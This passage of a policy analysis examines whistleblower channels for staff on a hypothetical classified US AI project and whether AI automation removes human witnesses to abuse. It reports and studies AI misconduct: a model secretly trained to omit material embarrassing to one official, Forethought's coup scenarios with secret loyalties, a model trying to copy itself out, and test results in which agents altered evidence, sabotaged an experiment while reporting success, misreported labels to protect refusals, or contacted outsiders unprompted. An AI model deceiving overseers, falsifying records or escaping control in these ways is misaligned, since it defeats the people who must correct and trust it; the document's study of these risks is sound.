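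- **Right to counsel:** The revocation interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer, and punishing him for representing earlier clients was not a legitimate reason for doing so.

The ruling is persuasive on these facts, partly because the government admitted that it had followed none of its usual steps. A more careful administration could avoid some of these problems by opening an individual review of a lawyer, finding a security concern and revoking the clearance on that basis. The lawyer would then have to show that the process itself was unlawful, because courts will not reconsider the security judgment. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government told Ali it would comply with the ruling during its appeal, but that agencies might try to revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons.

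Ali's distinction would not help most employees who lose their clearances. An agency that wants to punish an analyst will usually send a notice, give reasons and allow an appeal. An analyst who then claims that the stated reason is false is challenging the decision itself, which courts in Washington have generally refused to review even when an employee alleges a constitutional violation. An analyst would have a case like Zaid's only if the government skipped the usual process.

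The government appealed in January 2026. It argued in its brief that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on May 14, along with the cases of four law firms that Trump had also targeted. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reported that a government lawyer argued at the hearing that an existing order on clearances does not bind the President. If the court accepts that argument, a President could revoke a lawyer's clearance without following the rules that agencies normally use. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed the case as ongoing in July, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

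Even if Zaid wins, he will not have a right to see every client's evidence, because the agency still decides whether a cleared lawyer needs to know about a particular program. In the 2025 case, Andrew Bakaj had to ask Gabbard's office for access even though the complaint was about her.

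## Whether staff in a classified AI project could safely report abuse

By early December 2026, the US government was restricting some AI research at private companies, but nobody had publicly confirmed that it had classified any of it. If the government does classify some of this research, the companies' staff will depend on the reporting channels that intelligence employees use, or on similar ones in other departments. How safely they could report abuse would depend largely on which part of the government employed them or paid their company.

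### How close the government is to a classified AI project

On October 4, 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), to lead a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". It coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. The announcement, as reported, does not mention classified work.

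Clayton's new role still matters to whistleblowers. If the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) did not find a complaint about an AI program credible, the employee could take it to Congress only after getting security direction from the DNI, who now also leads the task force that promotes American AI.

The clearest signs of secrecy concern cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, adds that Google paused too. The sources said the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold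 a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

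None of these reports establishes that the companies' findings are classified. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to them, which a company can do with any trade secret. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers' own work might be classified and that they might lose access to it. But Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification since 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Research that a company pays for itself does not normally qualify. A government contract could change that, and so might a rule that gave the NSA control over the results.

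While the work is unclassified, an employee who wants to report abuse can describe it to any member of Congress without security direction. Talking to a reporter might still break a nondisclosure agreement, and the employee could face prosecution, because the Espionage Act covers information about national defense whether or not it is classified. Once the work is classified, the employee can lawfully give the details only to people the government has approved.

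### One engineer, four employers

Suppose a secret AI model summarizes reports for senior officials. An engineer on the project finds that someone has trained it to follow a hidden instruction to leave out material that would embarrass one official. The engineer has a few suspicious summaries and a training file that appears to contain the instruction, but does not know who ordered it.

This would probably count as an abuse of authority, which all the main whistleblower laws cover. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears most federal employees' reprisal cases, counts an official's arbitrary use of power to benefit a favored person as such an abuse. Whom the engineer could report to, and the remedy for a reprisal, would depend on who employs the engineer.

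| Employer | Inspector general | Committees in Congress | Main job protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency, such as the NSA | The agency's own, the Defense Department's or the ICIG | The intelligence committees | PPD-19 and 50 U.S.C. 3234 |
| The Defense Department outside its intelligence agencies | The Defense Department's | The armed services committees | The Whistleblower Protection Act for civilians; 10 U.S.C. 1034 for service members |
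| The Energy Department's defense programs | The Energy Department's | Whichever committee oversees the agency that the information concerns | 10 U.S.C. 6242, and the Whistleblower Protection Act for government employees |
| An AI company under contract | Usually that of the agency paying for the work | Depends on the agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234(c) for intelligence contracts; 10 U.S.C. 4701 for other defense contracts; 10 U.S.C. 6242 for Energy's defense work |

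The clearance statute, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), covers people in all four rows, but it requires reviewers to defer heavily to the agency.

At the NSA, if the inspector general finds the engineer's complaint urgent and credible, the intelligence committees should receive it within 21 days after the engineer confirms that it is meant for Congress. But if the NSA then fires the engineer in retaliation, the engineer has no right to sue.

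A civilian engineer in a Defense Department office that buys AI for the military who is fired for reporting to the inspector general can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a federal court. But the engineer cannot make the inspector general send the complaint to Congress, because the department's urgent concern procedure covers only its four intelligence agencies. The inspector general can choose to report a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the Secretary of Defense, who must then pass the report to Congress within seven days. The Secretary can stop the inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, but Congress must be told within 30 days.

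The Defense engineer could instead approach a committee directly. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects sharing classified information this way only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the disclosure reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A disclosure about a model that the military trained on its own maintenance records could meet both conditions, but one about a model trained on intercepted phone calls probably could not, and the engineer might be unable to explain the problem without describing the training data.

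The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and in 1999 Congress gave staff in the department's defense work a more direct route. Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, they may give classified evidence to the department's inspector general, the FBI, or the congressional committee that oversees the relevant agency, through either a member or a staffer with the right clearance. Nobody has to find the complaint urgent first, and the Secretary of Energy cannot block it.

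The engineer must first get guidance from the inspector general, who has to explain who can lawfully receive the disclosure and how to protect the secrets. The inspector general must also act to protect the engineer's identity and coordinate with any other agency that supplied the information. The law covers a disclosure only if the engineer reasonably believes that it provides "direct and specific evidence" of wrongdoing. The training file would probably meet that standard, but a few suspicious summaries might not.

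If the engineer complains of a reprisal, the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates unless the complaint is frivolous. The Secretary then decides whether a reprisal took place and can order a contractor to reverse it. If the contractor refuses, the Secretary may ask a court to enforce the order and award damages. The engineer has little reason to trust this process if the Secretary is the official whom the model favors.

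The fourth engineer works for an AI company, so the protections depend on the company's contracts. If the company has a contract with the NSA, section 3234 of the U.S. Code protects its employees. That apparently includes employees who work on other products, because the section's definition of who is covered refers to the employer and not to a particular contract. The section also expressly covers evidence that a colleague has accessed or shared classified information without authorization, so it could protect someone who reported a colleague for copying a secret model.

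If the contract is with another part of the Defense Department, the engineer could sue the company over a reprisal and ask for a jury. But the law that allows this excludes reports about an intelligence agency's activities and anything an employee discovers while working for such an agency. A company that sold the same model to the Army and the NSA could argue that the exclusion applied. S. 4631, the contractor bill that the Senate passed in May 2026, would remove the exclusion.

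The Department of Energy's rules on classified disclosures define a contractor broadly, including any commercial entity working under a "contract, license or other agreement" with the federal government (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). An AI company that licensed a model to a weapons laboratory might therefore qualify, although the statute refers to a contractor "of the Department" and protects only people engaged in the Department's defense activities.

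Employees who found the hidden instruction would have the least protection at a company with no federal contract. Section 3234 does not cover them, and neither do the laws for defense and Energy Department contractors. The ICIG has turned away a complainant who worked with intelligence secrets for an employer outside the intelligence community. If the NSA required AI researchers to hold clearances but gave their companies no contracts, it could bind those researchers to secrecy without giving them the usual protection for reporting abuse.

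The Energy engineer has the clearest right to take classified evidence to Congress, while the Defense civilian has the best chance of getting their job back.

### Whether training a model is an "intelligence activity"

The urgent concern procedure covers only problems that relate to an intelligence activity of the federal government, and the NSA engineer should be able to show that the problem does. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has read "intelligence activity" to mean work that the intelligence community carries out, and Executive Order 12333 defines it as whatever the order authorizes the community's elements to do. The order also authorizes them to research and develop technical systems for their missions. If the NSA trains a model to summarize intercepted messages, that training is part of how it produces intelligence.

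The argument is weaker when the link to intelligence is less direct. Suppose an AI company trains a general model with its own money, and someone there inserts the hidden instruction before the CIA buys it. An inspector general might find that the training was commercial and not an intelligence activity. But the CIA's use of the model clearly is one, and a model that secretly withholds information is a serious deficiency in that activity. The engineer should therefore describe how the model affects the CIA's work and mention the training only as the cause.

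Work for Clayton's task force would be harder to fit into the definition of an intelligence activity. The task force coordinates AI policy across the government, which is not what intelligence agencies do under Executive Order 12333. The DNI leads it, but that alone would not bring its work within the definition.

If the NSA's inspector general ruled that the hidden instruction was not an urgent concern, the engineer would still be protected from reprisal but might lose the protected route to Congress.

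### Safety fears and policy disagreements

A hidden instruction that favors an official is easier to report than a model that might be dangerous. If the engineer also wanted to report that the project is giving its model too much access to other computer systems, and that the model could escape human control, they would probably have to show "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

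Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) doubts that AI staff could easily prove this. Her paper, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines how the government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She argues that the timing and nature of the risks are hard to determine in advance, and that experts disagree about how large they are.

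In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the appeals court for federal personnel cases assessed a police chief's warnings about understaffing by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and what kind of harm it would be. An engineer's report that a model had twice tried to copy itself to an outside server during tests last week would do fairly well on likelihood and timing, but a report that the project was moving too fast would not, even if the feared harm was far worse.

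The agency would probably call the second report a policy disagreement, which the bans on reprisal do not cover unless the employee has reason to think the policy is illegal. This exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a government that builds powerful AI has to accept some risk, and an employee's preference for less risk is not in itself evidence of abuse.

Yet the exclusion works less well for AI than for most government programs. When an analyst objects to a drone campaign, senior officials can usually see the same facts and have judged them differently. In an AI project, the staff who test the model may be the only people who know how it behaves, so a warning that sounds like an opinion about risk may contain facts that senior officials don't have. To get protection, the employee should report those facts and save any argument about the project's pace for another time.

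Written safety limits, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for safety reasons, would also give staff something definite to report. If a binding federal rule required the project to stop training when a model showed certain abilities, and managers ignored it, an engineer could report the violation without having to prove how dangerous the model was. A company's voluntary safety policy would be less useful, because breaking it does not by itself break a federal rule.

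The 1999 law for staff in the Department of Energy's defense programs covers reports of violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and false statements to Congress, but not dangers to public safety. The department lists a separate program for contractors' employees that does cover substantial and specific dangers. But an engineer who wanted to give Congress a classified warning about such a danger would still have to argue that ignoring it was gross mismanagement.

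### When the recipient is not admitted to the compartment

A classified AI project would probably have its own compartment, and an inspector general's investigator might not be cleared for it. The ICIG could use its legal right of access to get an investigator admitted. Until then, the engineer should report only that a restricted program has a serious problem and ask for an investigator with access. The employee who complained about Tulsi Gabbard in 2025 also held back the compartmented details at first.

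Even an investigator cleared to hear the secret would need the access and expertise to test the model and examine its training data for a hidden instruction. The model might follow the instruction only when someone asked about the favored official. An inspector general with 14 days and no AI specialists could easily decide that the summaries showed an ordinary error and find the complaint not credible.

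Staff in a classified AI project might have fewer people in Congress to whom they could report abuse. The Defense Department can put its most sensitive work in a special access program, its version of a compartment. It normally reports on these programs to the defense committees, but under 10 U.S.C. 119 the Secretary can waive the usual reports and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. An engineer in such a program could not assume that an ordinary committee member was allowed to know about it, and would have no official list of the members who were.

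The Energy law deals with this better than the others, because the inspector general must tell the employee which people may receive the evidence. The department also has rules for handling the disclosure, which are independent of any limits in the Whistleblower Protection Act (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). But the law does not cover cases where nobody on the relevant committee has access to the compartment. The inspector general might have to negotiate access with the agency running the project, which would then learn of the complaint.

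Foreign staff could lose access to evidence of abuse if the government classified their project. AI companies employ experts from around the world, and Geo News reports that the companies might have to restrict key research to Americans or seek exemptions. A foreign researcher who found the hidden instruction just before classification could still describe it to an inspector general from memory, but the complaint would be weaker without the evidence.

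### When the order comes from the President

The hidden instruction could still fall under the urgent concern procedure even if the President ordered it. OLC's 2019 opinion treated President Trump's call with Ukraine's president as diplomacy, which no intelligence agency was carrying out. Here the NSA would be training and running the model, so the instruction would relate to an intelligence activity no matter who ordered it.

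Whether the order made the instruction lawful is a harder question. If the engineer's complaint relied only on an executive order, the President's approval might defeat it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed in 2007 that OLC believed a President who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has modified or waived it. A President cannot waive an act of Congress in this way. The National Security Act makes the DNI responsible for ensuring that national intelligence is "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", and a model that secretly protected one official would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The complaint would be much stronger if it cited this law.

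The government could reply that the Constitution lets the President decide what intelligence to give officials. That reply would have some merit if the President openly restricted a report to a few people, but less if the model gave officials summaries that they wrongly believed to be complete. The engineer doesn't need to win this argument to be protected, because the bans on reprisal require only a reasonable belief that the law has been broken.

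In practice, the President could still do much to obstruct the complaint. The White House could claim executive privilege over the order, and the President could dismiss the inspector general or the official the engineer trusted. If the NSA punished the engineer and its director ignored an external panel's recommendation, the DNI would have to inform the President. Only Congress could put independent pressure on the White House, so it is especially important that the complaint reach Congress.

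### What AI whistleblower laws and proposals would add

Lawmakers have so far written AI whistleblower laws mainly for commercial AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor to adopt clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn what companies do not publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power over the problem, and they can sue if the company retaliates.

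SB 53 could partly help an engineer at a California company who reports to an inspector general, because an inspector general is a federal authority. But the law protects only employees whose work is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. A model that hides embarrassing reports would be unlikely to qualify. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". California's general whistleblower law would fit this example better, since it protects reports of legal violations to government agencies.

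Neither state law permits anyone to disclose classified information to state officials, and neither could override federal secrecy rules. Even if someone reported only to an inspector general, a court could dismiss their suit if the federal government successfully asked it to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets and the case could not continue without that evidence. A contractor's employee who sued under federal law could face the same problem.

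Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law in AI work, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. If the Labor Department did not decide a reprisal complaint within 180 days, the employee could sue. The bill went to the Senate's labor committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

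The bill would help staff at an AI company that had no federal contract and whose work was unclassified, which is roughly the cryptography researchers' position now. It would help much less if the work were classified, because it contains no procedure for giving classified information to Congress. It also keeps the "substantial and specific" test, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks is unsuitable for AI. She describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This broader test would protect many more honest warnings, but it would also cover many disputes about how much risk to accept, so it would suit reports to a cleared inspector general better than reports to a wider audience.

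Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a channel inside the project. Staff could take a safety concern to a three-person panel with technical expertise, ideally from outside their chain of command. A surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous, and the employee could appeal. She bases this on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for professional disagreements, in which a panel must try to resolve the dispute, whereas some other agencies' dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear an objection.

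Such a panel would improve on the existing channels for technical safety concerns, because its members could understand the evidence and would already have access to the compartment. It would be less useful for reporting the hidden instruction if the project's leaders had ordered it. It would also be hard to keep a report anonymous if only three engineers had seen the training file.

According to the Office of Special Counsel, nobody has yet tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to settle this by amending the Whistleblower Protection Act and the 2013 law for contractors' staff. That would help the Defense civilian but not the NSA engineer, because the Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the NSA and the 2013 law has an exception for intelligence work. To protect the engineer, Congress would also have to amend section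 3234.

She proposes a faster channel for emergencies, modeled on a system the government set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time for urgent reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials in any agency could write these reports, but in 1979 only the NSA could transmit them to their final destination. If the NSA also ran the AI version, as she suggests it could, a warning about the NSA's own model would need a separate channel outside the agency.

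### What 30 earlier cases suggest

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to earlier whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Intelligence is the most common, with a fifth of the cases, and the NSA appears in three. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each case and recorded 58 facts about it from interviews, news reports and academic work.

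Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only confirmed cases, and the higher one also includes cases where the evidence was unclear. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent.

These figures do not show how likely an AI engineer is to face reprisal after a quiet report to an inspector general. The lists contain well-known cases, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that all of them involve people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing. Retaliation can make a case famous, so the sample may overstate how common retaliation is. The six intelligence cases are also far too few for a separate estimate for the intelligence community.

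Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported to someone outside their organization, and at least 83 percent eventually did. Beri and Baker note that another study of whistleblowers, without the same bias toward famous cases, found a similar shift toward outsiders. Someone at an ordinary company whose manager ignores a warning can try a regulator and then a newspaper, but in a classified project, going to a newspaper may be a crime. Of the four people in the sample who sought anonymity, three had leaked US government secrets to the press or to WikiLeaks. A classified AI project would therefore need someone outside it whom staff trusted to receive their reports, or some staff might eventually report to an outsider of their own choosing.

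Beri and Baker recommend a whistleblower office for the AI industry that would accept anonymous tips and pay informants a share of any fine. Rewards would make little sense when the government was the wrongdoer, since it would be fining itself. Their proposed advice service for people unsure whether they have found a violation would work well in a classified project, as long as the advisers had clearances. The Energy Department's inspector general is already required to give some of this help.

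### The case for tight secrecy

The government has good reasons to limit who hears about advanced AI. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who copied them could run the model without repeating the research, and the government could not get the copy back. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal AI companies' cryptography work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. According to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

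Leaked findings could do harm even if the model stayed secure. If an employee revealed how to break a common form of encryption, criminals might use the method before banks and hospitals could replace that encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in December 2026 that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this research. Others doubt that secrecy will work for long. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out the same research and that nobody could "maintain a monopoly over math".

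People could also use a reporting channel for reasons other than reporting abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse would ideally let any technical employee halt a training run, but she recognizes that a saboteur could pretend to have a safety concern. She suggests requiring a senior official's approval for any pause longer than an hour, or letting staff request a pause but not order one. A complaint could also be politically motivated, as Senator Tom Cotton alleged of the 2025 complaint about Gabbard. Opponents of an AI program could file a complaint to slow the program down or to make a secret dispute public.

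These are strong reasons to keep the evidence in secure places and to check complaints before acting on them, but they do not justify leaving an engineer with nobody to tell. The engineer who found the hidden instruction would not need to take the weights anywhere, because an inspector general could examine the model on the project's own computers. Even if the engineer had a political motive, the training file would still exist, and an investigator could test whether the model followed the instruction to protect the official.

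Secrecy conflicts more seriously with reporting when the complaint has to go to Congress. Each additional person who hears it adds some risk of a leak, but a committee can do little with a warning if it isn't allowed the information needed to understand it. The government could reduce the risk by giving a few members of each relevant committee, and a technically trained member of their staff, access to the compartment when the project began. They could then hear a complaint immediately, and the officials it concerned could not choose who heard it.

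## Whether automating the work removes the witnesses

In the hidden-instruction example, an engineer could report the abuse because the project needed someone to work with the training file. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could instead write the file, train the model and test it. If no person then learns of the abuse, even a very good whistleblower law is useless.

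### Why abuse of power has needed many people

An official who wants to abuse power on a large scale usually needs other people, such as soldiers, clerks or engineers, to do the work. Any of them may refuse or tell someone. If AI agents can do the same work and will obey the official, fewer people will be able to refuse or report the abuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, gives the fullest version of this argument. Even dictators depend on other people. Government employees can interpret orders loosely, refuse them or expose them, and a head of state who replaced these employees with loyal AI systems would escape that check. Secret weapons programs have also been hard to hide because they needed so many workers for so long.

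Forethought is especially worried about "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really works for one person. The hidden instruction is a small example. Adding a secret loyalty to a leading model in 2025 would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. An executive whose AI agents did the research could have them add one and have each generation of models pass it to the next. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and the military later deploys what those systems build.

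Forethought answers several objections:

- **Institutions would insist that AI obey the law.** Forethought agrees that there would be pressure for this. But leaders have legitimate authority and good reasons to want obedient systems, it is hard to specify what a system should do when orders and laws conflict, and a crisis could cut short the debate.
- **Careful testing would find a secret loyalty.** The testers might have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the model and its training data.
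- **Full automation is a long way off.** Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so partial automation could be enough.
- **A leader could simply remove the safeguards.** A government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company alone, and many people who would seize an easy chance at power would not work hard to create one.

These replies show that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is. Forethought also assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design. An agency could lose witnesses much sooner, once AI can do a single sensitive job, such as choosing whose messages to read.

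A single report can be enough to alert Congress, but an official can often replace a clerk who refuses an order. Refusal therefore stops the order only if many people refuse or the clerk is hard to replace.

### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose *n* people know about an abuse, and each has the same probability *p* of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

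About a dozen officials monitored President Trump's 2019 call with Ukraine's president, according to the complaint that the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed. If each of 12 people had a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 46 percent. With three people it would be 14 percent.

The complainant was not one of the dozen, so the people who can report an abuse include anyone the direct witnesses talk to. If software had replaced the listeners, those conversations would not have happened either.

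The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently. Colleagues often share fears. Suppose that half of all offices are so frightened that nobody would report, and that in the other half each person has a 10 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 5 percent, but extra witnesses add much less to the chance that someone reports.

| People who know | Chance of a report if each decides independently | Chance of a report if half of all offices are too frightened |
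|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 12 | 46% | 36% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

Shared fear seems to be common. Fear of retaliation was a reason not to report in more than 40 percent of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied. Many whistleblowers also doubted that anyone would act on a report, a doubt that a whole office can also share.

Automation is more dangerous than the formula suggests because a leader who cuts a team from 12 people to three can keep the most loyal. If each of the three has only a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that anyone reports falls to 3 percent.

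People also wait for someone else to act, which has the opposite effect. Suppose each of 12 witnesses has a 2 percent chance of reporting because they expect a colleague to do it, while each of three witnesses has an 8 percent chance. Both groups then have about a 22 percent chance of producing at least one report, so cutting staff would do little harm. But a leader planning an abuse is likely to choose the remaining staff for loyalty, which probably matters more than this effect in the cases Forethought worries about.

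### What exposed secrets suggest

The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate a real rate from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI.

Grimes calculated the chance of exposure within *t* years as 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *N* is the number of people who know the secret, *p* is each person's chance of leaking it in a year, and *φ* is the expected number of leaks a year from the group. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave values of *p* from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI.

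At the lowest of Grimes's three rates, keeping a secret for five years would require a group of fewer than 2,521 people, and keeping it for ten years would require fewer than 1,000, according to Alphr's *If your conspiracy theory were real, the secret would be out*. Groups of about those sizes would have a 4 to 5 percent chance of exposure. Grimes used his model to argue that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart, but it also implies that small ones could last. Even at the highest rate, 12 people would have only about a 3 percent chance of exposure in ten years.

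That is probably too low, because Grimes counted entire staffs as knowing the secret, using all 30,000 NSA staff for PRISM and about 500 forensic staff for the FBI. He acknowledged that this would lower the estimated rates. He also noted that only 28 FBI agents worked on the discredited hair analysis. Putting 28 into his formula instead of 500 raises the yearly rate to about 0.4 percent per person. Over ten years, that gives a 40 percent chance of exposure for 12 people and 12 percent for three, close to the figures from the simpler formula. A single case can't establish a general rate, but this one makes 5 percent over a decade look less arbitrary.

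Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rates could be much lower. Hagen adds that exposure may come too late to matter. In Beri and Baker's sample, 19 cases involved continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. The wrongdoing lasted about three years or more in half of them, and eight or more in a quarter. In all 19, someone succeeded in exposing it.

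Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets were not conspirators. Peter Buxtun, for instance, learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. This suggests that an organization can lose important witnesses even if it automates only work unrelated to the abuse, because a person doing routine work in the same office may see evidence of it by accident.

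Staff who lose their jobs to AI still remember what they saw. Grimes's 2016 formula for the chance of exposure can give impossible results when the number of people who know a secret shrinks. In one of his examples, 5,000 people know a secret and the number halves every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret has come out peaks at 12 percent after 14 years and then falls, but a cumulative chance cannot fall. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, instead added up the risk over time, which gives a total chance of about 30 percent on the same assumptions, most of it from the early years. An abuse that begins while a project still has many staff therefore carries much more risk of exposure than one that begins after they have left.

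### How much research AI agents now do

In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set a group of AI agents to work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had completed a version that a computer could fully verify. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's work and finished in 11 days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

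Software projects can also need very few people. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 AI agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, without a person actively directing them.

These results don't show that a few people could run a secret AI project. A proof checker can confirm a proof and a programmer can test whether a compiler works, but much research has no such test. Anthropic's project also relied on the company's existing models, computers and security, which many other people maintain.

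A secret project would still need people to run its data centers and guard its buildings, but most of them would know nothing about how it trained its models. The relevant number is how many people understand what a model is for and can inspect its behavior. The accounts of the proof and the compiler do not include that number, and nobody has published it for a classified project.

### Whether logs can replace witnesses

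Automated work can leave better records than human work. An official can give a subordinate an improper order in a hallway without leaving a record, but instructions to an AI agent pass through software that can log them. Those logs could also help an inspector general assess a complaint within the 14 days the law allows. In 2019, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) assessed the Ukraine complaint without seeing the White House's record of the call.

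But the people who run a project usually control its logs, and agents may help falsify other records. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his business. He asked an AI agent on his laptop to clean up the files. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In 119 of the 260 runs, the agent altered records that could have served as evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

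Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models would misbehave, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. They do show that a log should come from a separate system that the agents cannot edit, not just from an agent's own summary. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in one of those runs it then reported a routine success.

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that can reveal whether the file was later changed. Forethought suggests storing fingerprints of a model's weights in several safe places, and the same method would work for logs. However, a fingerprint can't recover an instruction that the system never recorded.

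There may also be far too much to read. The agents in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* produced about six billion tokens in 11 days, or roughly 4.5 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need about 150 years to read them all.

Inspectors would therefore need AI to read the logs, and that AI may not report honestly. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong in 86 percent of its answers. When they said the opposite label would have that effect, the error rate fell to 17 percent. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, though the transcripts concerned values that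 Claude models often defend.

A stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7 percent, but the model then gave no usable label in about three-quarters of its answers. An inspector general would do better to use models from more than one developer, have people check a random sample, and avoid telling the models what will happen to the people or systems they assess.

Someone must also have a reason to look. An employee who sees something odd can direct an inspector to the work done on a particular afternoon, which is much easier to search than everything a project has ever done.

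### Fewer people who may each see more

Automation could let each remaining employee see more of the project. In an ordinary classified project, managers divide the work so that most staff see only a small part of it. One person directing many AI agents might see the whole project and recognize an abuse that no specialist would have noticed.

Three people would each need about an 18.5 percent chance of reporting, almost four times as high as before, to match the 46 percent chance of a report from 12. Wider knowledge might raise the chance that much for people who would report any abuse they recognized, but it would not help if fear were keeping them silent. With so few suspects, a leader could also easily work out who had complained.

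*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on reporting inside AI companies, argues that as AI takes over research, the remaining staff may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct. A manager who reads only summaries could approve months of work without seeing a hidden instruction. The person who sees the most of the work may be the leader who ordered the misconduct.

### Experiments on models that refuse or report

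AI models might refuse to take part in an abuse, or report it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities in tests that presented it with evidence of serious wrongdoing. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which gives models such evidence and tools for contacting outsiders, and counts how often the models use those tools.

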